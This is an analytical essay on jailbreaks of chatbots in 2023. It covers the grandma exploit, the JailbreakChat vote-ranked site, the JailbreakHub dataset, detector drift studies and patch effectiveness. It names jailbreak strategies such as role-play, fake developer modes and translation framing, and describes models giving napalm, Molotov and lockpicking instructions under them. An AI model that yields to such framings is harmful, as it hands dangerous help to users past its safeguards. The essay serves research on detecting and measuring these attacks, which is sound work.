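Shimony and Dvash think the original worked through emotional persuasion, and they cite *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. Chatbots learn from human conversation, in which people often give in to someone who is grieving or tired. This explanation fits the locket well but fits the film script and the cartoon poorly, since neither of those appeals to sympathy.

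The philosopher Millière's explanation covers more of the versions. He thinks the story puts the chatbot's aims of being helpful and being harmless in conflict. In his view, the chatbot can't reason about which aim should take priority, so it follows whichever tendency the wording activates more strongly.

He points out that a modern model can readily identify a grandmother reciting napalm recipes as unusual when asked directly, which counts against the objection that the chatbot simply fails to notice how absurd the story is. He thinks the absurdity helps mainly because it makes the request unlike the harmful requests that developers use in safety training. His explanation fits the cartoon, but it also fits most other jailbreaks, so it can't explain why the grandmother in particular caught on.

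Millière also prints the story as a template with blanks for the dangerous product, which makes it a universal jailbreak in the usual sense. Researchers need a fixed text to repeat a test, but the result then applies only to that text. A user who retells the story in other words may do better or worse.

### Patching a story that users can rewrite

Kotaku's article has no comment from Discord or OpenAI, so it is unclear what either company changed in April. Discord switched Clyde off by 1 December 2023, more than seven months after the grandma exploit. Redact suggests that Clyde's record of slurs and napalm recipes might have been a reason, but also notes that The Verge, a technology news site, called the reason "unclear". Discord had described Clyde as an experiment from the start.

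Mein-MMO reported that OpenAI had "apparently" fixed the Windows trick in 2023. Inclined blamed Clyde's failure on Discord's use of an older model and claimed that the old jailbreak prompts didn't work on GPT-4. But both the CyberArk rewording and the Windows 7 lullaby worked on the newer GPT-4o.

Tech Monitor reported in 2023 that developers usually dealt with jailbreaks by having testers try tricks until one worked, then adding that trick to the training data so the model would resist similar attempts. Publicity could affect which tricks got attention. Vaibhav Kumar, a student who had invented a jailbreak, said he emailed OpenAI about it and heard back only after his prompts became popular on Reddit and Twitter.

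Leyla Hujer, co-founder of Preamble, a safety company that worked with OpenAI, told Tech Monitor that preventing all jailbreaks would be hard because "human language is just incredibly complex". Her company had one language model attack another until it found something unexpected. This method could, in principle, find versions of the grandma story that no person has posted yet.

Blocking known wording can work against a long text like DAN. Here it would catch copies of the Clyde message but miss the locket version. A filter broad enough to stop every story about a dead grandmother would also block people who are grieving. Checking the answer makes more sense, because a list of napalm ingredients is recognisable whoever is supposed to be reciting it. But a filter that checked only the reply would still pass the six characters Bing read from the locket, because they look harmless on their own.

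It is just as hard to tell when the exploit has died out. A long period without sightings suggests that people have stopped sharing a fixed text, but they could still be telling the grandmother story in ways that nobody recognises. The user who revived it in 2025 didn't need a copy of the old message, and used the story on a model that didn't exist when Annie posted the screenshot. If a chatbot refuses the 2023 text today, this shows only that the old wording has stopped working. A tester would have to try many new versions with different payloads before concluding that the idea had stopped working too.

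## JailbreakChat, a public list ranked by votes

In early 2023, Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, built JailbreakChat, a site that ranked jailbreak prompts by visitors' votes. Piet and colleagues later used vote counts from archived copies of the site to estimate which prompts people might have chosen on each day of that year.

### One page in place of scattered posts

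Albert had been experimenting with OpenAI's GPT-3 since the summer of 2022 and came across Reddit's jailbreak forums after ChatGPT's release. He was soon writing new jailbreaks almost every day. In an April 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*, he described the forums as disorganised. People posted huge blocks of text, good prompts were mixed in with random ones, and anyone who wanted to build on an earlier prompt might have to hunt for a post from two months before.

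Albert scraped prompts from Reddit and other forums into one list and added his own. At first he planned a section for each chatbot, but dropped the idea when he found that the same prompts worked on all of them with slight changes. Visitors could copy a prompt quickly or send someone a link to it. Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* that they could also submit prompts, and Piet and colleagues mention that submissions were briefly vetted before they went up. Albert thought the list helped prompts improve faster because everyone could see which ones were working and start from the latest.

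Some of the prompts were reworked versions of earlier ones. Freethink's *How ChatGPT "jailbreakers" are turning off the AI's safety switch* reports that one called UCAR came from the blog Pirate Wires and that Albert reworked it. On 18 March he announced UCAR and another prompt, AIM, on Twitter as new additions to the site. Both used stories within stories, which he compared to the film *Inception*.

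On 9 June 2023 the top prompt was Dev Mode v2, a version of the Developer Mode prompt. According to the prompt, OpenAI had introduced a special mode in 2022 to test for bias, and ChatGPT probably didn't know about it because its knowledge ended in 2021. Metz describes two others. In one, the chatbot played an evil confidant and cheerfully explained how to pick a lock. The other, TranslatorBot, which a visitor had sent to Albert, presented the forbidden request as a translation job. Albert said it could get GPT-4 to give detailed instructions for a Molotov cocktail.

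### Votes and the jailbreak score

The page ranked prompts by upvotes minus downvotes. New visitors saw the most popular prompts first, so those were the most likely to get more votes. A prompt could stay near the top partly because it had been posted early.

Albert added a second measure, the jailbreak score. He wrote about 50 questions, ranging from requests for a swear word to requests for seriously dangerous help, and put them all to GPT-3.5 with each prompt. GPT-3.5 then judged whether each answer was offensive, and the tally became a score from 1 to 100. This is a looser test than checking whether the answers gave the user what the questions asked for, because a rude answer to a question about building a bomb could raise a prompt's score without explaining how to build one.

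Both measures became less reliable when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Albert said in VentureBeat's *Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch* that fewer than 10% of the jailbreaks he had catalogued for earlier models worked on the new one. He acknowledged on the site's launch page, Product Hunt's *Jailbreak Chat*, that the scores still came from GPT-3.5. Votes cast before GPT-4 also stayed in the totals unless the voters changed them. A prompt with a high score and a high rank could therefore fail on GPT-4.

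### The argument over publishing

On 16 March Albert posted the first jailbreak that he considered reliable against GPT-4's filters, and the tweet got more than 1.4 million views. Some replies asked why he had posted it, and Albert (2023) gave three reasons in *Report #5*, an issue of his newsletter. He expected a thousand people writing jailbreaks to find many more kinds of attack than ten researchers in a lab, and he thought it better to find the weaknesses now than in a much more capable model five years later. He also suspected that OpenAI's later training had made the underlying model narrower and duller, and he wanted to expose this. Finally, he hoped that jailbreaks, being flashy, would draw people from outside the field into a debate about AI.

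Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly agreed with the first reason. He shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

Albert defended publishing jailbreaks without first telling OpenAI and giving it time to fix them. He said OpenAI already knew about many of these weaknesses, and that Vaibhav Kumar, whose idea he had extended for the GPT-4 jailbreak, had tried to contact the company weeks earlier. He also distinguished jailbreaks from flaws that expose users' private information, which he thought people should always report confidentially.

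Kumar's experience is the strongest part of this reply, because a private report does little good if nobody answers it. But even when a developer knows about a weakness, other people can exploit it until it's fixed. On that point, Albert argued that a determined person could find much of the same information online, and said that GPT-4's jailbroken answers didn't go into much detail.

Albert's own tests gave some reason for doubt. When he tried one of the same jailbreaks on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, he was "a little shocked" by how specific some of the answers were. He knew that prompts carried over between chatbots, and a prompt that does little harm on one may do more on another. He said he posted a jailbreak on Twitter only after it had gotten a chatbot to answer his worst test questions, including how to make a weapon, and he kept the worst answers to himself. This offered limited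 protection, because a reader with the prompt could ask the same questions. Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that most of what she saw was "playful hacker behavior" but that people could also use it in less playful ways.

It is hard to tell whether publishing the prompts helped OpenAI. Albert told The Cognitive Revolution that he knew "for a fact" that the company looked at his site and used some of its ideas in further training, but he didn't say how he knew. He told VentureBeat that jailbreaks usually took a while to patch and that most stopped working when OpenAI trained the model further or replaced it. Most of the prompts he listed failed on GPT-4, which is consistent with OpenAI having trained against them. However, OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content, so general safety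 training may explain many of those failures.

Brockman had also said that OpenAI was considering a bounty programme for people who attacked its models. The bug bounty that the company announced in April paid researchers for reporting security flaws but excluded jailbreaks. Albert (2023), in *Report 8*, suggested three possible reasons: OpenAI was already getting the work for free, it didn't consider jailbreaks a serious concern, and there were too many variants to reward them all. He partly accepted the last point but thought OpenAI could still pay for new techniques, which recur across many variants. He agreed that jailbreaks were a minor issue at the time, but saw them as a warning about what people would be able to do with stronger models.

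By 2026 Albert was leading Claude Relations at Anthropic, according to his speaker biography on the site AI Engineer. By then the company had also set up a reporting channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The company doesn't pay for reports, but the channel addresses the objection Albert faced because it gives the developer time before publication without requiring the researcher to stay silent.

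### The list stops growing

Albert made the site's code public on 20 April 2023. His last numbered weekly newsletter went out on 11 May. On 30 June, he announced in *Anthropic's first prompt engineer* (Albert, 2023) that he had joined Anthropic. He explained what would happen to the newsletter but didn't mention JailbreakChat.

Shen and colleagues write that the site "ceased updating after May 2023", and the 79 prompts they took from it date from February to May. But Piet and colleagues describe it as maintained until 2024. They collected 188 snapshots of its data that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saved between 26 February and 27 December 2023.

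The two accounts are compatible if the list stopped growing in May but the site stayed online and people kept voting. Neither paper offers this explanation, but the prompt counts are consistent with it. Piet and colleagues ended up with 76 prompts, three fewer than Shen and colleagues, although their snapshots continued for seven more months. They had removed prompts that needed several messages or had no slot for a payload, so their count may omit a few late additions. But if the list had kept growing at its spring pace, they would probably have ended up with many more.

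There were several snapshots on some days and none on others. To fill the gaps, Piet and colleagues assumed that votes changed at a constant rate between snapshots, then averaged the result over each day. If a prompt gained a hundred votes in one evening and the next snapshot came four days later, the reconstruction would spread that gain evenly over the whole gap between snapshots.

### From votes to a guess about use

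Piet and colleagues used votes to model which prompts people chose each day. Their model assumes that novices choose prompts in proportion to net votes, and experienced users in proportion to how fast the votes are growing.

Suppose that prompt $i$ has $v_i$ net votes and gains $g_i$ votes a day. Any negative value counts as zero. With equal numbers of novices and experienced users, the chance that someone picks prompt $i$ is

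$$P_i = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{g_i}{\sum_j g_j}.$$

The following example uses invented numbers for three prompts:

| Invented prompt | Net votes | Votes gained per day | Share among novices | Share among experienced users | Share in an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old favourite | 600 | 2 | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Steady prompt | 300 | 3 | 30% | 15% | 22.5% |
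| Newcomer | 100 | 15 | 10% | 75% | 42.5% |

The newcomer leads despite having only a sixth of the old favourite's votes. Its lead depends on half the users being novices, a figure Piet and colleagues chose rather than measured. If 70% were novices, the old favourite would lead by 45% to 29.5%. The two would tie at about 57% novices.

The links between votes and users' choices of prompt are also assumptions. A novice might take the first prompt on the page every time, or try several until one works. An experienced user might avoid a prompt that is rising quickly, expecting OpenAI to notice it soon. Many users may have found their prompts elsewhere and never seen the site. Researchers could compare the model's shares with jailbreaks found in real chat logs, such as those in *WILDCHAT*, but Piet and colleagues do not report doing so.

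Patching causes another difficulty. When a prompt stops working, disappointed users may downvote it, and its growth then drops to zero or below. In the model, experienced users abandon the prompt at once, but novices would not give up a prompt with 600 net votes until it had received hundreds of downvotes. Real novices might also keep trying a famous prompt that no longer works. The model could then be right about their attempts, but it would be of little use for estimating how many succeeded.

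### What happens before the peak day

Piet and colleagues also estimated when each prompt became known. They used its peak day, the day it received the most net votes, and treated this as the moment it went viral. They discarded all of the prompt's earlier vote data.

The definition could mean the day with the highest running total or the day with the largest gain. The second reading makes more sense because a prompt that has already reached its highest total has no growth left, so the model's experienced users would never choose it.

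On this reading, a prompt uploaded in April could first appear in the reconstructed history in August, if it gained most of its votes that month. That would explain why Piet and colleagues write that their 76 prompts first appeared at various points throughout 2023, even though the list had probably stopped growing in May.

The rule can also change which prompt leads. If the newcomer in the invented example has its biggest day next week, the model excludes it today, and the old favourite's share rises from 35% to about 53%. The history then omits people who are already copying the newcomer.

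Discarding these votes is tolerable in a test for detectors, which only requires that prompts arrive in a plausible order. But it makes the data a poor guide to how soon people start using a jailbreak after it is published, because the first days after publication are the most likely to be missing. A developer deciding what to fix first would want data from those days.

### How quickly a detector falls behind

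Piet and colleagues drew ten prompts for each day at random according to the model, about 3,000 over ten months. They added 900 jailbreaks from JailbreakHub and 19,650 harmless messages from *WILDCHAT*. They then trained a detector, a small language model that decides whether a message is a jailbreak before the chatbot answers.

A detector trained only on data from the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. In both cases, it wrongly flagged about one in a thousand harmless messages.

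As a remedy, Piet and colleagues had the detector label each week's messages as jailbreaks or harmless, then retrained it on those labels as if they were correct. People labelled only the first month's messages. This version caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, the same share as a version for which people labelled every message each week. The detector without retraining caught 95.8%.

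A detector that learns from its own answers can reinforce its mistakes. Self-training worked here because the prompts changed slowly, so each week's jailbreaks resembled ones the detector already recognised. It also depended on how much people had labelled at the start. When they labelled only the first week, the self-trained detector could no longer keep its false-alarm rate down to one in a thousand. At a rate of three in a thousand, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% for the version for which people kept labelling new prompts.

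Some of this slowness may come from how the test was built. More than three quarters of its jailbreaks reuse the same 76 texts with different payloads. If the list stopped growing in May, this part of the data contains nothing written in the second half of the year, and only the JailbreakHub prompts could add later inventions. Piet and colleagues also assumed that users didn't know about the detector and weren't trying to get around it. Real users who found their messages blocked would probably reword them, as DAN's authors did, and the detector could fall behind much faster.

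Piet and colleagues also tested the detector on AutoDAN and GCG, two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were not in its training data. Among the attacks that drew a harmful answer, it caught 10% of the AutoDAN ones and 14% of the GCG ones.

A second method did better on these because it classified prompts by their effect instead of their wording. When a chatbot's reply seemed harmful, another model separated the reusable jailbreak text from the specific request. The system then combined that text with ten different harmful requests and sent them to a test model. If the answers covered at least five kinds of harm, the system counted the text as a universal jailbreak. The method caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks.

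It was less accurate on the familiar human-written prompts, and running it on every message would have cost too much. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts to new techniques, which the analysts could add to the ordinary detector's training. The method would also detect a jailbreak that nobody had posted or voted on, if someone had used it and got a harmful reply.

### From the website into research test sets

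Shen and colleagues collected prompts from JailbreakChat and counted everything on the site as a jailbreak. The site supplied 79 of their 1,405 jailbreak prompts, less than 6%. Piet and colleagues recovered the site's prompts and their votes from archived snapshots.

The JailbreakChat and JailbreakHub collections therefore overlap, and Piet and colleagues removed JailbreakChat's prompts from the JailbreakHub data to avoid counting them twice. They put the number of these prompts at 50, not 79, and don't explain the difference. If a prompt does well in tests based on both collections, the tests may have used the same text. Even the original listing could be a copy, as with UCAR, which came from a blog and reached the site through Albert.

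Piet and colleagues also adopted the site's format, adding its payload slot to the JailbreakHub prompts that lacked one so that all the prompts would look alike. They then filled the slots with more than 3,900 different harmful requests from other research datasets, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising a few common questions. The test messages therefore combine prompts that people really shared with requests those people may never have made.

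Piet and colleagues also drew their test prompts according to the vote model, so a popular prompt can appear many times and an unpopular one hardly at all. A detector that recognises the favourites of 2023 will score well even if it misses most of the obscure prompts. This is reasonable if votes tracked use, since a developer cares most about the jailbreaks that people try. Otherwise, the score gives too much weight to what visitors to one website liked.

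## JailbreakHub and the 1,405 prompts traced across platforms in 2023

JailbreakHub is a collection of 15,140 prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, including 1,405 jailbreaks. It draws on 14 sources, unlike JailbreakChat, which recorded votes on a single website, so researchers can use it to find the same wording on Discord in April and on Reddit in August. Shen and colleagues released the first version of their study in August 2023 and revised it in May 2024, after adding seven months of data.

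### What the collection contains

The sources are three subreddits, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts.

Shen and colleagues mostly relied on users' labels to decide what counted as a jailbreak. On FlowGPT, they took the prompts that uploaders had tagged as jailbreaks. On AIPRM, a browser extension with a library of prompts, they looked for the word "jailbreak" in the title, description or text. As a check, three people independently judged random samples of 200 ordinary prompts and 200 jailbreaks and almost always agreed. Their agreement suggests the category is clear, but it doesn't show how often the users' labels were right.

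The total of 1,405 is a poor estimate of how many jailbreak prompts existed. For the first version of the study, the researchers collected only 108 prompts from 79,436 posts on r/ChatGPT, because a post needed a suitable tag and a standard layout. They presumably missed prompts pasted into comments. The proportion of jailbreaks in the collection, about one in eleven, also means little, because the researchers took only jailbreaks from r/ChatGPT but thousands of ordinary prompts from AIPRM.

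### Sorting prompts by wording

To find out which prompts were versions of one another, Shen and colleagues compared all 1,405 in pairs, which makes nearly a million comparisons. They used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. A common way to convert this distance, $d$, into a similarity between 0 and 1 is to divide it by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1:

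$$s(a,b) = 1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}.$$

Changing "Feed my cat" to "Feed her cat" takes two substitutions and one insertion, so the distance is 3. The longer sentence has 12 characters, counting spaces, so the similarity is 1 − 3/12 = 0.75. "Give Tom tuna" could be an instruction about the same cat, but it is 11 edits away from "Feed my cat" and 13 characters long, so the similarity is only about 0.15.

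The researchers linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5, which would link the two "Feed" sentences and leave the tuna sentence unlinked. They chose this threshold after looking at the distribution of similarities, and it kept 0.457% of all possible links, or roughly 4,500.

Links alone don't show where one family ends and the next begins. Prompt A can resemble B, and B can resemble C, even if A and C have little in common. Shen and colleagues therefore used the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with many more links inside them than chance would produce. It tries to maximise a quantity called modularity:

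$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta_{ij}.$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between prompts $i$ and $j$, or 0 if they have no link. Prompt $i$'s links have total strength $k_i$, and all links in the network have total strength $m$. If the links were random, the expected strength between the two prompts would be $k_i k_j/2m$. The factor $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the two prompts are in the same group and 0 otherwise, so only pairs in the same group count toward the total.

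The algorithm starts with every prompt in its own group. It then moves each prompt into whichever neighbouring group raises $Q$ the most, until no move increases $Q$. After that, it treats each group as a single point and repeats the procedure, merging groups until $Q$ stops rising.

The algorithm found 131 families, with a modularity of 0.851. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140, with slightly lower modularity, so the choice of algorithm made little difference to the count. A different threshold could have changed it more.

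Because the method compares characters, it would split up versions of the grandma exploit that share only the idea. It can also separate prompts that share text. If someone copies a prompt in full and adds new instructions of the same length, half of the longer text is new, so the similarity is exactly 0.5 and the method doesn't link the two prompts. This may be one reason DAN's name is prominent in four of the eleven largest families instead of one.

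### Regulars and one-time posters

Of the 803 accounts, about 632 (78.7%) posted a single jailbreak prompt. Only 28 (3.5%) were active for more than 100 days. These 28 shared an average of nine prompts each, or about 250 in total, which is 18% of the collection if no prompt is counted twice.

The most active user refined and shared 36 jailbreak prompts on three Discord servers between February and October 2023. This user also discussed strategy with others and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to prompts for GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Few uploaders on FlowGPT did the same. The site requires them to say which model a prompt is for, and about 90% of the jailbreaks there were for GPT-3.5 and less than 3% for GPT-4.

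The data track accounts rather than people. Someone who posted once on Reddit and once on Discord looks like two one-time posters, so the true number of regulars may be higher. The data also don't show whether an account's owner wrote a prompt or copied it.

A company would have needed months of posts to identify the 28 accounts. It could then have monitored them easily, but it would still have missed most of the prompts.

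### From Reddit and Discord to websites

The first version of the study included 666 jailbreak prompts collected through early May 2023, of which 295 came from Discord, 205 from Reddit and 164 from websites. From September, more than 75% of new jailbreak prompts came from websites.

In the first version of their paper, Shen and colleagues warned that people were deliberately moving from public platforms to private ones. In the revised version, they describe a move to prompt-sharing websites, which anyone can visit. A few months of data from 14 sources had apparently been too little to establish a general trend, and the later finding could have the same weakness.

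The websites may also have grown because people began sharing different kinds of prompts. JailbreakChat can't have contributed to this growth, because its prompts in the collection stop in May. Two of the eleven largest families, "Exception" and "Narrative", first appeared after May and only on FlowGPT. The typical "Exception" prompt sets up a sexual role-play, so some of the new website prompts probably came from people writing erotic fiction rather than from DAN's old audience moving elsewhere. Shen and colleagues attribute the growth to websites that offer a prompt and a chatbot as one package, while Reddit and Discord serve more to promote them.

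Earlier in the year, prompts had usually reached websites last. On average, a family appeared there 23 days after its first sighting on Reddit or Discord. The real delay was longer if the collection missed an early Reddit post, as it did with DAN, and shorter if it missed an early copy on another website.

In the spring of 2023, many prompts reached the websites about three weeks after they first appeared elsewhere. By the autumn, a developer that watched only Reddit and Discord would have missed most new prompts.

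### The "Anarchy" family and requests for secrecy

Families that started on Discord took longer to spread. The clearest case is "Anarchy", named after an amoral character that the chatbot has to play. It was first seen on Discord on 3 April 2023 and reached websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142 days, in late August.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the delay "may be intentional", because Discord users asked others to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. People may not have complied, and the prompt might have spread slowly for other reasons. Still, 142 days is long compared with the usual delay and is consistent with the users' stated aim.

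The secrecy was limited, because the researchers had found the Discord servers through a public directory and OpenAI's staff could have done the same. Asking members not to repost a prompt would hide it from OpenAI only if the company read Reddit without joining the server.

"Anarchy" was last seen on 9 September, 17 days after the family reached Reddit. OpenAI may have noticed the prompt there and blocked it, which would justify the Discord users' worry, or people may have lost interest. The researchers tested no version of GPT-3.5 from between June and November, so their data can't show whether a patch came in September.

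A secret prompt may be as urgent for a developer as a public one. Fewer people can use it, but it may keep working for longer, so its total use could be higher or lower than a public prompt's. JailbreakHub doesn't have the usage records needed to tell which.

### Why large families last longer

More than 90% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. These small families lasted an average of 42 days and spread across two sources and two accounts, while the large ones averaged 208 days, seven sources and 24 accounts. Shen and colleagues suggest that effectiveness might explain the difference, since people share and revise the prompts that work.

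Some of the difference would arise even if every prompt worked equally well, because a family with more sightings has more chances of an early one and a late one. Suppose that $n$ sightings fall at random within a period of $T$ days. They divide the period into $n+1$ gaps, counting the ones before the first sighting and after the last, and each gap has an expected length of $T/(n+1)$. The lifespan covers the $n-1$ gaps between the first and last sightings, so its expected length is

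$$T\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

Size alone lengthens a family's expected lifespan. With $T = 360$ days, roughly the length of the study, a family with two sightings would have an expected lifespan of 120 days, and a family with nine would have one of 288 days, or 2.4 times as long.

The large families lasted about five times as long as the small ones, a wider gap than random scatter over a whole year would predict. Both kinds also lasted for less time than random scatter would predict, so sightings apparently came in bursts. Running the formula backwards gives an estimate of how long each burst lasted. A family of two with a lifespan of 42 days fits a period of 126 days, and a family of nine with a lifespan of 208 days fits one of 260. On these rough figures, people went on posting prompts from the large families for about twice as long as prompts from the small ones, even after allowing for the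 number of sightings.

The calculation treats every small family as having two prompts and every large one as having nine, but their sizes varied. If some families had only one prompt, their lifespan of zero days would also have lowered the average for small families.

Some large families' recorded lifespans are also too short because the data ended soon after their last sightings. "Exception" was last seen on 17 December 2023 and "Narrative" on 18 December, but people may have gone on posting these prompts for months.

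The numbers of sources and accounts are weaker evidence for the researchers' explanation. If each prompt in the data is one posting, a family of two prompts can't come from seven sources or 24 accounts, however well the prompts work.

The best test of the explanation is whether prompts from large families succeeded more often. The researchers tried 55 prompts from the eleven largest families and 129 from the rest on GPT-3.5. The average success rates were close, at 68.5% for the large families and 64.4% for the others. The large families did have more of the strongest prompts:

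| Success rate on GPT-3.5 | 55 prompts from the largest families | 129 prompts from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 27.3% | 12.4% |
| Above 80% | 67.3% | 38.8% |
| Average | 68.5% | 64.4% |

The averages were so close only because some prompts in the large families had low success rates. Since 37 of the 55 succeeded more than 80% of the time, the other 18 must have averaged less than 45%.

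There is some support, then, for the idea that effective prompts spread, but many widely shared prompts were mediocre and some obscure ones were highly effective. Popularity may also make prompts more effective, because a family with many users gets many attempts at improvement, and a few of them will succeed. A developer who patched only the most widely copied prompts would have left unpatched 16 prompts from this sample of lesser-known families, each with a success rate above 95%. Eight of the 16 came from Discord and only two from Reddit. *PrompTrend* also reports that, on later models, jailbreaks from Discord succeeded more often than those from Reddit, though both success rates were below 3%.

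### Success rates on the models of 2023

To measure how often the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited, from fraud and malware to legal and financial advice, and checked the questions by hand. They picked five prompts from each of the eleven largest families: the earliest, the latest, the one most similar to the rest and two at random. They asked every question with every prompt five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model.

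There were too many replies for people to read, so a small Chinese language model, ChatGLM, classified each one by whether it answered the question. Its labels were correct for 90% of the 400 replies that the researchers also labelled by hand. At that error rate, the four-percentage-point difference between the large and small families deserves little weight.

The tests covered six models that were available in 2023:

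| Model | Success with no jailbreak prompt | Average with a jailbreak prompt | Best jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March version) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 (March version) | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The high figures in the first column come largely from questions there was little reason to refuse, such as requests for financial advice. On illegal activity, GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of the questions without a jailbreak prompt and 51.7% with one. For GPT-4, the rate rose from 1.3% to 54.4%. Averages over all 13 uses therefore hide most of the effect on serious requests.

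Sometimes a jailbreak prompt caused a refusal. GPT-3.5 wrote campaign emails when asked directly, but refused when the user first pasted an "Exception" prompt, because the character it was playing existed only for sex and did not write emails. This is one reason questions on political lobbying got answers more often without a jailbreak.

People had written most of these prompts for ChatGPT, but the best ones worked on all six models. Five prompts had a success rate above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earliest of them had been online for more than 240 days, so OpenAI evidently hadn't dealt with it in that time.

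Separate filters did little to stop the average jailbreak. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks what the chatbot has written, lowered the success rate of the most effective prompt by 43 percentage points but the average rate by only nine. Filters from Together and Nvidia lowered both rates by about two or three points.

### The update of November 2023

The researchers repeated the tests on two later versions of GPT-3.5. The June version made almost no difference, but the November version did:

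| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak prompt | Largest families, average | Largest families, best prompt | Other families, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

On the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts from the largest families (70.9%) had a success rate below 10%. The model answered plain questions as often as before, and someone who pasted in a well-known jailbreak prompt now got an answer far less often than someone who just asked. The apparent safeguard against jailbreak wording would explain this difference.

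These were fixed versions of the model that programmers could call directly. People using the ChatGPT website may have had different versions, or extra filters, so the table doesn't show when a prompt stopped working for them.

The study may have contributed to the patch. In its first version, from August 2023, the researchers reported that they had disclosed their findings to OpenAI, and they linked to their data. OpenAI could have trained the November model on the same prompts the researchers later used to test it. There is no evidence that it did, but if it had, the patch would look more effective in this test than it was against jailbreak prompts in general.

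Three of the 129 lesser-known prompts, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still succeeded more than 80% of the time, while none of the 55 well-known prompts did. This difference could easily be chance, because at the same rate only one or two of the 55 would have done so. It could also be that OpenAI had concentrated on the wordings that people shared most.

Small changes in wording made the blocked prompts partly effective again. Shen and colleagues reworded them automatically, using machine translation, paraphrasing by a chatbot and random spelling mistakes. Depending on the method, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, and the best prompt's rate rose from 47.7% to between 52% and 86%. Fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to do better than the blocked original.

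A blocked original is easy to outperform, though. Even with the most successful method, the average prompt did slightly worse than asking with no jailbreak at all. The update had made the shared prompts much less useful to ordinary users, because copying a popular one was no longer enough. Users willing to try several versions of a good prompt could still get through, and a developer would learn little about them by counting the old prompts that no longer work.

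### Who can write a jailbreak prompt

The many one-time posters in JailbreakHub suggest that writing a jailbreak took no special training, but most of them could have copied their prompts. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether writing one requires such training. They also collected 448 jailbreak prompts from many of the same places, including JailbreakChat, FlowGPT, Reddit and Discord, and left out prompts with negative votes.

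The researchers sorted the prompts by strategy instead of wording. Almost half, 218, asked the chatbot to simulate a different AI, as DAN does, and 141 used role-play. This would group the napalm-factory grandmother prompt with the *Rick and Morty* episode prompt, which Levenshtein distance could not do. The sorting relies on human judgment, but two people who sorted the prompts separately largely agreed.

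The success rates in the two studies differ widely. Yu and colleagues found averages of between 20% and 29%, depending on the strategy, across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. They counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, which should have produced higher figures than the stricter test in JailbreakHub. Their questions were more serious on average, with none about legal or financial advice, but that can't fully explain the gap, since Shen and colleagues got 51.7% on illegal activity alone. The two sets of prompts came from overlapping sources, so a developer could have reached quite different conclusions about the same threat depending on which study it read.

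Jailbreak prompts in JailbreakHub averaged 555 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. They grew longer over the year, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI released updates. The studies also seem to disagree about whether longer prompts work better. Shen and colleagues found no significant link between length and success, while Yu and colleagues found a significant one and concluded that length helps.

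The correlations are close, at 0.16 in the JailbreakHub tests and between 0.18 and 0.26 in the other study (1 would be a perfect correlation). Shen and colleagues calculated theirs from 55 prompts, too few to distinguish such a weak link from chance, while Yu and colleagues used 448. Prompt length is probably correlated with success, but only weakly.

For the experiment on writing prompts, Yu and colleagues recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT before. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at five or less out of ten. The researchers called them novices and the other half experts. They asked everyone to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, with as many attempts as they liked. They explained what a jailbreak prompt is but gave no examples.

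Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the story, and ChatGPT refused every time. Many of them then found a way to get it, but some novices never got past a refusal. The experts had more successful attempts, and their best results were more detailed. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write the prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference.

The experts' advantage came partly from published prompts. Forty-one experts imitated existing prompts to some degree, and they often reused familiar names such as DAN. The novices' ideas were more varied. Some pretended that the fake story would protect somebody from harm, an approach the researchers had not seen in their collection, and everyone who tried it got at least one detailed story. Knowing the famous prompts seems to have helped people succeed while narrowing what they thought of trying. Participants rated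 their own expertise, so the experts may also have been better for other reasons.

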